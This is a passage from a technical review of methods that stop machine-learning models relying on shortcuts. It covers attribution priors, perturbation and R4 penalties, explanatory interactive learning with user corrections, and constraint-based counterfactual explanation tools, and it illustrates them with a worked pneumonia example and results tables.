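| Ordinary training, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 |
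| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP performed best, but leaving out the patched images achieved more than half of its improvement without using annotations in the loss. The gradient penalty's poor result is hard to interpret because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings.

Contextual decomposition can also help with shortcuts that aren't tied to one part of the image. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are inverted in testing. Since a single pixel shows colour but not shape, Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Random guessing would give 10%.

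A prior can increase a model's reliance on a feature as well as reduce it. Rieger and colleagues used CDEP to increase the importance of race in a model that predicts reoffending, so that the network would learn how other features, such as age, differ between groups. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly classed as high risk fell from 47% to 39% for Black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Hiding race from the model instead gave 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

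Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) generalise the idea in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. They define an attribution prior as any penalty on a model's attributions that training can minimise along with the ordinary loss. They object to using gradients to measure attribution because of saturation, where a feature matters but its gradient is zero.

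The right-reasons term can miss a model's reliance on the tag. Consider a version of the pneumonia model whose score is 0 while the sum of the two features is below 0.5, rises in a straight line to 1 at a sum of 1.5, and stays there. Every combination of opacity and tag gets the same score as in the original model, so a patient with the opacity but no tag still scores only 0.5. But the training patients have sums of 0 or 2, where the score is flat, so the gradient for the tag is zero for all of them and the term adds no penalty.

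Expected gradients, the measure that Erion and colleagues introduce, also uses the gradient at points between patients. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference patient to the patient being explained, multiplies by the difference in the feature, and averages the results over references from the training data. For a patient with both features, half of the references are identical to the patient and contribute 0. The other half have neither feature, and the score rises along half of the line from them, which gives 0.5. The tag's attribution is therefore 0.25, and a penalty can reduce it.

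Expected gradients requires extra computation, but researchers disagree about how much. Rieger and colleagues found it too slow to test on the skin images. Erion and colleagues reply that errors in Rieger and colleagues' version of the method caused the differences in speed, and that one random reference per example is enough in training. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that expected gradients took about 130 times as long per training step as another attribution method on a standard image network (1.12 seconds against 0.0086). That test used 32 references, so it does not contradict the claim that one is enough.

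### Priors about patterns of importance

Erion and colleagues' priors describe how importance should be spread over the features, without marking any feature as irrelevant. For images, their penalty adds up the differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth explanations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, the penalty more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. The researchers had allowed a loss of up to ten percentage points when they set the penalty's strength. When they allowed only one point, the gain in robustness was modest.

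Another prior, used to predict how leukaemia patients respond to drugs, penalises differences in importance between genes that interact. A network trained with it predicted better than one without a prior. A control with randomly rewired interactions did not, so the benefit came from the biological knowledge and not just from having a penalty. A third prior favours sparsity, with most of the importance on a few features. Averaged over 200 repetitions, it improved predictions of ten-year survival when the model was trained on only 100 patients.

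Experts sometimes know the properties of each feature but not how those properties relate to its importance. *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* (Weinberger, Janizek and Lee, 2019) trains two networks together. One makes the predictions, and the other uses facts about each feature, such as whether a gene regulates other genes, to estimate how important the feature should be. The loss penalises differences between the predictor's attributions and these estimates.

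The method lowered the mean squared error in predicting a marker of Alzheimer's disease from 0.78 to 0.67, using data on 12,326 genes from 1,742 samples. Replacing the facts about genes with random noise gave an error of 0.82, and adding the facts as inputs gave 1.06. On a leukaemia task with 217 patients, the error fell from 0.94 to 0.79. These results are encouraging but not firm, because they come from five splits of the data and the standard errors in the Alzheimer's test, about 0.13, are larger than the improvement.

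Such priors help a model ignore noise when data are scarce, but they protect less against shortcuts. A sparsity prior would favor a pneumonia model that used only the tag just as much as one that used only the opacity. Weinberger and colleagues' second network learns from the same data as the first, so it can learn that administrative features are important if they predict the label.

### Perturbing the irrelevant features

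Another way to make a model ignore a feature is to change the feature during training and require the same answer. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, add this term to the ordinary loss:

α · max ℓ( f(x + ε·m), y )

The mask m marks the irrelevant features, ε is a change of at most κ to each of them, and ℓ is the classification loss after the change. Training aims for the right answer even under the worst permitted change. Developers can estimate this worst case by averaging over random changes, searching step by step for a harmful change, or calculating an upper bound on the loss for all permitted changes.

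Heo and colleagues argue that penalties on gradients work only if the whole model is very smooth. In a small example with two features, a network trained with the gradient penalty ignored the irrelevant feature at every training point, but its decision boundary curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, but weight decay also limits what a model can learn from relevant features. Training on perturbations gave a nearly straight boundary without weight decay. Heo and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for Gaussian processes, which are easier to analyse than networks. They show that with the gradient penalty, there is a lower limit on how much the output changes when the irrelevant feature changes, and this limit shrinks only as the model gets smoother. With perturbations, there is an upper limit on that change, which falls as training covers more of the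 possible changes.

Perturbations work less well when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model in which D irrelevant features equal the label exactly and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with random perturbations gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 9, this is 0.9 for a single irrelevant feature but only 0.36 for 16 of them, the number of pixels in a Decoy MNIST square. Each of those pixels gets little weight, but their combined weight is larger than the relevant feature's. Heo and colleagues therefore combine perturbations with the gradient penalty, and report 20% to 90% fewer errors than the best earlier method.

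### Robustly right for the right reasons

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) returns to gradients but no longer relies on the gradient at a single point. In a highly curved network, an imperceptible change to the input can alter the gradient drastically while the prediction stays the same. A small gradient for a feature at a training example is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores that feature, and penalizing the gradient there provides little training signal.

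Their loss, called R4 (for "robustly right for the right reasons"), looks for the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each example:

ℓ( f(x), y ) + λ · max ‖ m · ∇f(x + m·ξ) ‖

where ξ is any change of size up to ε. The mask appears twice. Inside the gradient, it lets only the irrelevant features vary, and outside, it makes the penalty count only the gradients of those features. If the largest of these gradients is δ, then changing the irrelevant features within the neighbourhood cannot move the output by more than δε(1 + ε/2). The model remains free to react strongly to everything outside the mask, and the loss has no weight decay term.

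The table shows what four of the penalties measure on the curved pneumonia model, for the tag of a patient with both features.

| What the penalty measures | Value for the tag |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the patient (Ross and colleagues) | 0 |
| Expected gradients (Erion and colleagues) | 0.25 |
| Fall in the score when the tag disappears (Heo and colleagues) | 0.5 |
| Largest gradient as the tag varies from 0 to 1 (Ghitu and colleagues) | 1 |

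The last two values depend on the size of the neighbourhood. If the tag can change by only 0.4, the patient stays on the flat part of the curve and both values are 0. Ghitu and colleagues therefore use moderate to large values of ε.

Finding the exact maximum takes too long for any realistic network, so they offer three approximations:

- Rand-R4 tries random changes to the masked features and keeps the worst. It is simple and works on large models, but it will usually miss the true maximum.
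- Adv-R4 moves the masked features step by step in the direction that alters the gradient most, returning to the permitted neighbourhood whenever it leaves. It too can only underestimate the maximum, and large models may adapt to this particular kind of search.
- Cert-R4 replaces each masked feature with an interval, from x − ε to x + ε. It passes the intervals through the network layer by layer, first forwards and then backwards, to get an interval that must contain every possible gradient. The result is a guaranteed upper limit, but often a loose one.

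The published formulas for these approximations measure how far the gradient changes from its value at the example, whereas the loss penalises the gradient's size. In the original, linear pneumonia model, the tag's gradient is 0.5 everywhere, so a penalty on change alone would leave the shortcut in place.

Ghitu and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of test examples where a model performs worst. When a model relies on a shortcut, this is often the group for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In their datasets, the shortcuts are coloured patches added to skin images (Decoy DERM), backgrounds that correlate with the label in the plant photos, and the words "spielberg" before positive film reviews and "jonah" before negative ones (Decoy IMDB).

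| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Skin cancer | Plants | Decoy IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 0.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 64.7 |
| Perturbations and gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 | – |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 74.0 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 83.0 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 | – |

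Cert-R4 beat the older methods on all four datasets where the researchers report results for it, though its lead over the combined method on the skin cancer images is well within the variation between runs. Adv-R4 and Rand-R4, which need less computation, are less reliable. Adv-R4 did worse than the combined method on skin cancer, and Rand-R4 did worse than it on the plants, where Rand-R4's results had a standard deviation of 29 points across runs. On a subset of ImageNet, a large photo collection, Adv-R4 raised a measure of reliance on the main object from 48.5 to 68.5 and kept accuracy at 99.1%, whereas the gradient penalty raised the measure to 51.6 and lowered accuracy by more than three points.

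The gradient penalty also lowered average accuracy on the skin cancer images from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that this network had become insensitive to the whole image, including the lesions. Such a network trivially satisfies the right-reasons term because it is also insensitive to the patches.

Weight decay complicates the comparison. When Ghitu and colleagues removed the masks but kept weight decay at its usual strength, the methods that used weight decay hardly got worse. They suspected that weight decay, more than the masks, had produced much of the success reported for earlier methods. This is plausible because weight decay spreads weight evenly over features that carry the same information. If the opacity covered nine pixels and the tag one, weight decay would give the opacity 90% of the total weight without any mask.

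A mask also covers only the shortcuts someone has noticed. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a model kept from using one shortcut may rely more on another.

### Priors that no expert draws

Drawing a mask for every training image is slow, so researchers look for faster ways to make masks. Simple rules are enough to locate some shortcuts. Rieger and colleagues found the patches in the skin cancer images by dividing each image into segments and marking those whose colour differed clearly from typical Caucasian skin. The rule suited that dataset, but it would need to be changed for darker skin.

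Boxes around objects are another source of prior knowledge, and many image collections already include them. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses these boxes for image classifiers, and the outline of the correct button for AI agents that click on a screen. A box is a rough prior because useful evidence may lie outside it, so the method does not suppress everything there. It ranks image regions by how well each preserves the prediction when kept and how much removing it weakens the prediction. The loss penalises the top-ranked region only if it lies outside the box, and lower-ranked regions outside the box only for what they add.

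In the original pneumonia model, the score is 0.5 whether only the opacity is kept or only the opacity is removed. The method calculates a region's value by adding the score with the region kept to 1 minus the score with it removed, so the opacity's value is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The opacity and tag together have a value of 2. If the opacity ranks first, the tag adds 1, and the loss penalises that amount. With weights of 0.9 for the opacity and 0.1 for the tag, the tag adds only 0.2, and with weights of 1 and 0 it adds nothing. Chen and colleagues report better accuracy on both kinds of task, but they call the screen experiment preliminary because it was a single run on 936 tasks.

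Language models can supply priors for text. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) describes CAP, which gives the language model Llama-3-8B a sentence and a list of possible categories. CAP hides random words and scores each word using the resulting probabilities of the correct category. The list is meant to bring out words that separate similar categories. For example, "check" distinguishes a question about an alarm from a request to set one, while "alarm" does not. A much smaller model, RoBERTa, is then trained with a penalty for attributions that differ from the prior. The strongest version combines CAP's scores with LIME scores from the language model and attributions from a RoBERTa model already trained on the task.

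On Banking77, a set of customer questions in 77 categories, this combination raised accuracy from 92.6% to 93.5%. On questions altered to include misleading keywords, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 85.0%. The larger gain is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers used CAP's own scores to choose the misleading keywords. Outside knowledge also doesn't explain all of the improvement, since attributions from the earlier RoBERTa model alone gave 93.0% and 77.9%. With only five training examples per category, those attributions alone did slightly better than the full combination on ordinary Banking77 questions, at 79.1% against 78.6%. A prior taken from an earlier model can make training more stable, but it can't correct a shortcut, because it repeats what that model learned. If the pneumonia model's attributions were used this way, the next model would be trained to give the tag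 as much credit as the opacity.

A segmentation model such as Segment Anything can outline objects in images without training on the task. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, tested its outlines as priors on four photo collections. Their table shows that accuracy on all four was 0.1 to 2.7 percentage points lower when training with the outlines than without a prior, although the paper's text says the outlines helped. Segment Anything has no information about the task, and it sometimes outlined the surroundings instead of the object.

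Hong and colleagues therefore train a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. The masker is trained to find a region that gives the classifier high confidence in the correct class when used alone, while the rest of the input gives low confidence. Further terms keep the mask small and smooth, and the classifier's loss penalises explanations that differ from the mask. This method, ALIGN, beat training without a prior on three of the four collections and fell 0.1 points short on the other. When they trained on one collection and tested on another, ALIGN did better than ordinary training in eight of the 12 combinations and worse in four, with changes ranging from a gain of 6.6 points to a loss of 7.6.

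The masker learns from the same labels as the classifier, so it has no independent information about which evidence is legitimate. In the pneumonia model, a mask that keeps only the opacity gives a score of 0.5 inside the mask and 0.5 outside, a difference of 0. A mask that keeps both the opacity and the tag gives 1 inside and 0 outside, a difference of 1. The masker's main objective therefore favours the mask that includes the tag.

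## User corrections that retrain the model

The penalties described above require someone to know in advance which features are irrelevant. In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), users instead correct the model after seeing its explanations. A radiologist only has to recognise that a hospital tag is irrelevant when an explanation shows it, rather than foresee that the tag will become a shortcut.

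### The loop

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides the loop in which user corrections retrain the model into four modules called Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise.

The Select step picks the items the user will review. The system can pick them at random or pick those with the least certain predictions, or the user can pick them. Explain gives the model's prediction for each item and an explanation of it. Some XIL methods accept any explainer, while others depend on a particular one, which limits the models they can correct. Obtain collects the user's correction and puts it into a form that training can use, which for images is usually a mask. Revise changes the model by adding either a term to the loss or new examples to the training data. The loop repeats until the model is good enough or the limit on interactions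 is reached.

A correction can mark the model's wrong reasons or the right ones. Friedrich and colleagues consider wrong reasons easier to name, partly because the relevant part of an image is usually much smaller than the rest. Marking the right region also does not guarantee that the model stops using a shortcut elsewhere in the image.

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, suggest a few rounds of ordinary labelling before showing the user any explanations. A model with little training can have arbitrarily bad explanations, which may draw the user's attention to irrelevant parts of an item.

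### CAIPI and counterexamples

CAIPI, the original XIL method, comes from Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*. It starts with a few labelled examples, a large pool of unlabelled ones and a fixed number of rounds. After fitting a model to the labelled examples, it repeats these steps:

1. Select an item x from the pool, typically one that the model is unsure about.
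2. Compute the model's prediction for x and explain it with LIME.
3. Show the user the item, the prediction and the explanation.
4. Obtain the correct label and, where needed, a set C of features that the explanation treats as relevant but the user considers irrelevant.
5. Turn C into counterexamples and add them to the labelled examples, along with x.
6. Fit the model again.

If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the user has nothing to correct. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right label and can ignore the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user supplies a correction to the explanation, C. Ordinary active learning cannot handle this last case, because the user's label would only confirm the model's prediction.

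A counterexample is a copy of x that keeps its label but has a new value for one irrelevant feature. CAIPI makes c copies for each feature in C, so marking three words with c = 5 adds 15 copies. The new value can be random, a chosen alternative, or a value from another training example of the same class. The last option would not help the pneumonia model, since every sick patient in its training data has the tag.

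Random values do help. To see how much, code each feature as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the label as +1 for pneumonia and −1 for healthy. The model flags a patient whose score is above 0. Training minimises the average squared error plus a ridge penalty, a form of weight decay, of 0.1·(w₁² + w₂²). If r is the correlation between the opacity and the tag, the best weights are

w₁ = (1.1 − r²)/(1.21 − r²) and w₂ = 0.1·r/(1.21 − r²)

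In the original data, r is 1. Adding four copies of each patient's record, with the tag set at random in each copy, reduces r to 0.2 because only one version in five still has the original link.

| Copies per patient | Correlation | Weight of opacity | Weight of tag | Score with opacity but no tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

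The copies work because their average squared error, (1 − w₁)² + w₂², is smallest when the model puts no weight on the tag and predicts the label from the opacity alone. Teso and Kersting make a similar argument for support vector machines, classifiers that keep a margin between the classes. Copies that lie exactly on the margin must all get the same score even though their irrelevant feature differs, which pushes that feature's weight towards zero.

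A radiologist would not make corrections for every patient. If only one patient in a hundred gets four copies, the correlation stays at 0.96 and the weights move only to (0.61, 0.34). The example also favors the method, because the opacity predicts the label perfectly, so the model can stop using the tag without losing accuracy.

Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on small photos of clothing with the same kind of grey squares as Decoy MNIST. Without corrections, a network classified 48% of test images correctly. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and five raised it to 86%, about the same as the 85% from Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty. However, the corrections were perfect because a program generated them for all the training images.

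Another test shows that a correction works only if the model can express it. The images were 5 × 5 grids of coloured squares, and two rules fitted the labels equally well. Under the corner rule, a positive image has four corners of the same colour, and under the row rule, its three top middle squares all differ in colour. Corrections had little effect on a support vector machine whose penalty spreads weight over many features. One whose penalty sets most weights to zero normally favoured the row rule, but it moved clearly towards the corner rule when the corrections supported it.

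Teso and Kersting also used the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. With corrections, the model's explanations agreed better with a list of relevant words throughout the process. An automatic procedure had chosen those words, so the test measures agreement with a statistical standard rather than with human judgement.

### Corrections in a training penalty

A user's mask can also go straight into the right-reasons term as the annotation A. In the pneumonia example, a penalty of strength 5 on the tag means minimising

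(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.1·(w₁² + w₂²) + 5·w₂²

The result is (0.89, 0.02), almost the same as with four counterexamples per patient. The algebra is the same whether a developer wrote the mask before training or a radiologist drew it after seeing an explanation.

Counterexamples work with any model, including those without gradients, but they take up storage and make the training set larger. Teso and colleagues note that a penalty avoids the extra storage and shortens training, especially for large models. However, the penalty only works with models whose explanations are differentiable.

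### How the methods compare

Friedrich and colleagues compared six ways of using corrections. Five add a term to the loss, and the sixth uses counterexamples, as CAIPI does. The table shows accuracy on test images where the known shortcut was absent or no longer predicted the label.

| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
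| RRR (penalty on input gradients) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| RRR-G (penalty on Grad-CAM scores) | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR (penalty using second derivatives) | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP (penalty on contextual decomposition) | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT (reward for focusing on the object) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

The best methods came close to the accuracy of networks trained on images without grey squares (98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing), so they removed almost all of the shortcut's effect. HINT, the only method that rewards right reasons, did not improve accuracy on the clothing images.

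No method improved accuracy on the skin images. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the images contain other shortcuts, and the explanations of a corrected network pointed to one, the dark corners of some photos. A user could mark these corners in the next round of feedback. This would not be possible if the mask were drawn only once, before training.

They also measured how much of the shortcut's area the explanations marked as important. On Decoy MNIST, RRR cut this share from 23% to 0% when the explanations came from input gradients, which RRR also uses in training. When the explanations came from LIME, the share fell only from 60% to 32%. A developer who checks a corrected model with the explainer used in training may therefore overestimate the improvement.

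Real users make mistakes, so Friedrich and colleagues also tried faulty masks. The table gives the change in test accuracy on Decoy MNIST, in percentage points, relative to the uncorrected network.

| Area the mask covers | RRR | RRR-G | RBR | CDEP | HINT | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole square | +19.9 | +18.5 | +20.2 | +18.2 | +17.7 | +20.0 |
| Half of the square | +19.6 | +9.5 | +17.2 | +17.9 | +17.7 | +6.7 |
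| An unrelated area | +3.3 | −4.2 | −22.1 | +17.8 | +4.1 | +0.3 |

Counterexamples suffer most from incomplete masks because each copy still contains half of the shortcut. CDEP improved as much with a meaningless mask as with a correct one, so its gain here can't have come from the knowledge in the mask.

RRR overcame the shortcut with a few dozen masks, while counterexamples needed considerably more feedback. Every method except CDEP and RBR restored the network's accuracy even after it had trained for 50 passes through the data and relied heavily on the squares.

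### A biologist corrects a plant model

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) used XIL to detect a leaf disease in sugar beet. Their data were 2,410 images of leaf discs lying on agar, a nutrient gel. The images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many wavelengths of light instead of the usual three colours. A network reached 99% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on healthy leaves and its accuracy on infected leaves. That was suspiciously high, because only about half of the infected samples had visible symptoms.

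Grad-CAM explanations showed that the network identified infected leaves by the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar did reflect light differently under healthy and infected samples. A plant biologist reviewed the predictions and explanations and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this rule into a mask for every image and retrained the network from its initial weights, with a penalty on Grad-CAM scores outside the leaf. Balanced accuracy fell to 95%, and the explanations highlighted the leaf, often the diseased spots themselves.

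No test images without the shortcut existed, so the researchers replaced the background of the test images with a uniform average.

| New background | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the background areas | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the original network clearly depended on the background. The correction reduced that dependence but probably did not end it, because a network that ignored the background would have stayed at 95% no matter what replaced it. The change in the explanations is weaker evidence than these scores, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength by looking at the explanations it produced.

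The correction worked less well on ordinary colour images. Balanced accuracy fell only from 89% to 87%, but no penalty strength between 0.1 and 1,000 made the network stop using the background entirely. The corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths that colour images do not record. Retraining can reduce a model's reliance on one kind of evidence, but the data must contain other evidence to replace it.

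In this loop, the biologist gave only one rule, which a program applied to all the images. In effect, the rule was a prior that she wrote in response to the explanations.

### Correcting a gender classifier

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* tests corrections where the shortcut is less clearly defined than a tag or a square. The data were 1,830 photos, each showing one person, half labelled male and half female, and the network often relied on the surroundings. Each round selected five photos and used the dataset's outline of the person in place of a user's correction. CAIPI's counterexamples kept the person and altered the background, for instance by inverting its colours.

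The researchers selected either photos the network was unsure about or photos it classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. The table shows some of the results, with Grad-CAM explanations.

| Method | Photos selected | Accuracy | Share of explanation on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | – | 74.6% | 74% |
| CAIPI, 1 copy | Uncertain | 75.4% | 70% |
| CAIPI, 5 copies | Uncertain | 71.2% | 82% |
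| CAIPI, 5 copies | Confident | 66.1% | 58% |
| Penalty | Confident | 71.1% | 67% |
| CAIPI with penalty, 1 copy | Confident | 73.3% | 51% |

Combining the two methods gave the best balance, with much less focus on the background and little loss of accuracy. CAIPI's one gain in accuracy came from classifying about two more photos correctly in a test set of 257.

The paper also reports fairer errors, but this evidence is weak. Women accounted for 53.8% of the misclassified people before correction and 52.0% after CAIPI with five copies of confident photos, but overall accuracy fell by more than eight points in that setting. On 257 test photos, the number of misclassified women rose from roughly 35 to 45, and the number of misclassified men from roughly 30 to 42. The errors became more balanced because the classifier got worse for both groups, slightly more so for men. The outlines also include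 clothing, so the corrections could not discourage the network from using clothes to classify people.

Photos that the network classified confidently usually improved its focus more than uncertain ones, which is the opposite of the usual advice in active learning. A plausible reason is that a shortcut is easiest to correct in cases where it works. The pneumonia model is confident and correct about every training patient, and half of each prediction is attributed to the tag. A system that selects only uncertain cases would therefore show the user none of these patients.

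### Faults the selected items do not show

Users can correct only the faults they see, and CAIPI chooses which items they see. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) call the resulting problem narrative bias in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*. If a model makes confident mistakes in some region of the data, a system that selects items the model is uncertain about will rarely choose any from that region. The user then sees items and explanations that make the model look better than it is.

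They demonstrated this on artificial data with 941 blue points and 100 red ones, the red ones grouped in 25 small clusters. After 140 rounds, the system was still selecting points only around the red clusters it had already found. Adding explanations to the selected points would not have helped, since none of them came from the clusters it had missed.

Explanatory guided learning lets the user choose the examples used to retrain the model. The system summarises the whole model in about 5 to 30 rules taken from a small decision tree. The user looks for a bad rule or a misclassified item and supplies an example that the rules get wrong. The system then retrains the model. A doctor can quickly judge a rule like one from hepatitis data, which predicted death for patients aged 39 to 48 with a certain blood value above 73.

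On the artificial data, this approach had an average F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.52 and 0.55 for two forms of active learning. The advantage was less consistent on 15 real datasets, which Popordanoska and colleagues tested both in their original form and with confident mistakes built in. According to their table, user-chosen examples had the best or joint best score in 15 of these 30 tests.

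Popordanoska and colleagues measured narrative bias as the model's score on the items shown minus its score on test data, so a positive number means the items make the model look better than it is. On the artificial data it was about 0.3 for active learning and −0.69 for their method. The negative value largely follows from the design, because the simulated user submitted a mistake whenever one was available. A real user would have to find those mistakes, and reading a full set of rules takes more effort than checking one explanation. The researchers therefore suggest letting the system choose most items and showing the rules from time to time.

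Rules can also fail to reveal a shortcut. The rule "flag if there is an opacity" matches the pneumonia model's predictions on all of its training data, so a radiologist who saw only that rule would find nothing to correct.

Another solution is to generate examples that expose the fault. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach because attribution maps cannot highlight a missing feature and can overlook reliance on size, position or colour. The system generates a counterfactual version of a training image, and a teacher, who may be a person, judges whether the evidence for the original class is actually gone. If it is not, the system adds the counterfactual to the training data with the original label.

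For instance, few men in a collection of celebrity photos are blond, so a model may treat a male face as evidence against blond hair. When asked for a "non-blond" version of a blond woman, the system sometimes produces a blond man. The teacher rejects the change, and the model gets a new example of a blond man. For the pneumonia model, the system could remove the tag from a sick patient's X-ray and leave the opacity. The radiologist would say that the patient still has pneumonia, which would add an example the training data lack, a sick patient without a tag.

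The teacher's answers also help decide when to stop. Validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images, so Bender and colleagues rely on the share of counterfactuals the teacher accepts rather than on accuracy. They report better results than competing methods on five datasets. They acknowledge that human teachers are impractical when an experiment needs thousands of judgements, and they also use artificial teachers with privileged information.

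Most of these experiments simulate the user, so they don't show how well real people would correct explanations. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this with 713 people in two studies. Participants saw blurred photos, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The classifier was fictional, and the researchers controlled when its errors appeared. In one study the boxes were correct 60% of the time overall, but for some people the share rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, and for others it fell from 80% to 40%.

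An earlier study by Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's successes first relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Its participants could not correct the system. In the later study, where participants could, the order of the errors had only a small and inconsistent effect on the quality of their corrections, which was generally satisfactory. This suggests that the order in which a system presents items is a minor concern, at least for a task as familiar as finding a face. The concern about narrative bias remains, because all participants in the later study saw the same images and no fault was left out.

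## User feedback that changes the explanation but not the model

People who receive explanations often cannot retrain the model, but they can give feedback that changes the explanation and not the model. A loan applicant, for example, can tell the explainer that a suggestion is impossible and ask for another.

### Adding and withdrawing constraints

ReasonX works on decision trees, in which each path is a list of conditions on the features that leads to one class. It represents these conditions as linear constraints (equations and inequalities between weighted sums of features), and users write their own requirements in the same form. They can fix a feature, allow it only to rise, or tie it to another feature. The system combines these requirements with each path to the requested class, discards the combinations that no case could satisfy, and returns the rest. Because the answer is also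 a set of linear constraints, the user can include it in the next query.

State and colleagues demonstrate this on artificial data with two features. The user enters a case with the values 1,100 and 661, which the tree puts in class 0. The session then goes as follows:

1. The user asks for the reason. The first feature is above 1,004 and the second is above −55.5.
2. The user asks what would lead to class 1 with a confidence of at least 0.8. There are two answers. Either the second feature is at most −55.5 and the first at most 1,043.5, or the second is above −55.5 and the first is between 466 and 1,004.
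3. The user requires the second feature to stay at 661. Only the second answer remains, so the first feature has to fall to between 466 and 1,004.
4. The user withdraws that constraint and requires the first feature to stay at 1,100 instead. The system returns "No answer", because both regions need a lower value.
5. The user withdraws this constraint too, requires the two features to be equal, and asks for the nearest such case. The system returns the nearest case in each region: (1,004, 1,004) at a distance of 0.18, and (−55.5, −55.5) at 0.89.

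Constraints apply until the user withdraws them. Users can also describe only part of a case. In another example, a tree predicts that water is liquid if the room temperature plus the warmth added by a heater is between 0 and 100 °C. A user who enters only a room temperature of −10 °C learns that the heater must add between 10 and 110 degrees for the water to be liquid.

In step 4, "No answer" means that no change to the second feature alone leads to class 1 with the required confidence. It can also mean that the confidence threshold is too high, or that the tree is a poor copy of another model. For models that are not decision trees, ReasonX uses a surrogate tree. On census data about income, a surrogate three levels deep agreed with the original model on 92% of held-out cases. With surrogates of this kind and no user constraints, ReasonX found counterfactuals for 96 of 100 people, while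 DiCE, which searches with the original model, found them for all 100. ReasonX's counterfactuals were much closer to the original cases, but they lie just across the surrogate's boundary, which may differ from the original model's boundary. To check an answer, the system can sample 10,000 cases from it and count how many the original model puts in the requested class.

An answer can also stop being valid when the bank retrains its model. State and colleagues trained two decision trees on different halves of the census data. For one person, the first tree changed its prediction once capital gains exceeded 5,095.5, and the second only above 5,119. If that person followed the first explanation and raised their capital gains to 5,100, the second tree's prediction would not change. With ReasonX, a user who has both models can ask for a counterfactual that changes both predictions.

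### Reusing an earlier search

ReasonX computes every revised query from scratch, whereas *UGCE* (Fragkathoulas and Pitoura, 2025) reuses the previous search. UGCE is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate counterfactuals and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. It scores candidates by whether they change the decision, how close they are to the original case and how few features they change. If the user rejects the best candidate and adds a constraint, UGCE repairs only the candidates that violate the constraint and continues the search.

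The table compares this method with a fresh search on five datasets. Each time is the total for everyone in the dataset who received an unfavourable prediction.

| Dataset | Time, fresh search | Time, reused search | Counterfactual found, fresh | Counterfactual found, reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 22 s | 18 s | 99% | 95% |
| Home equity loans | 37 s | 31 s | 99% | 92% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 39 s | 29 s | 93% | 48% |
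| Census income | 4.2 min | 2.7 min | 99.6% | 80% |
| Census income, 2023 | 58 min | 22 min | 99.99% | 57% |

Fragkathoulas and Pitoura attribute the lower success rates to the difficulty of leaving old solutions that have become dead ends. They call the rates "slightly lower", which is hard to reconcile with the COMPAS result. Reuse also saves little time for any one user, at most about a tenth of a second. It would make more sense with slower models, and a system could still start a fresh search whenever reuse fails.

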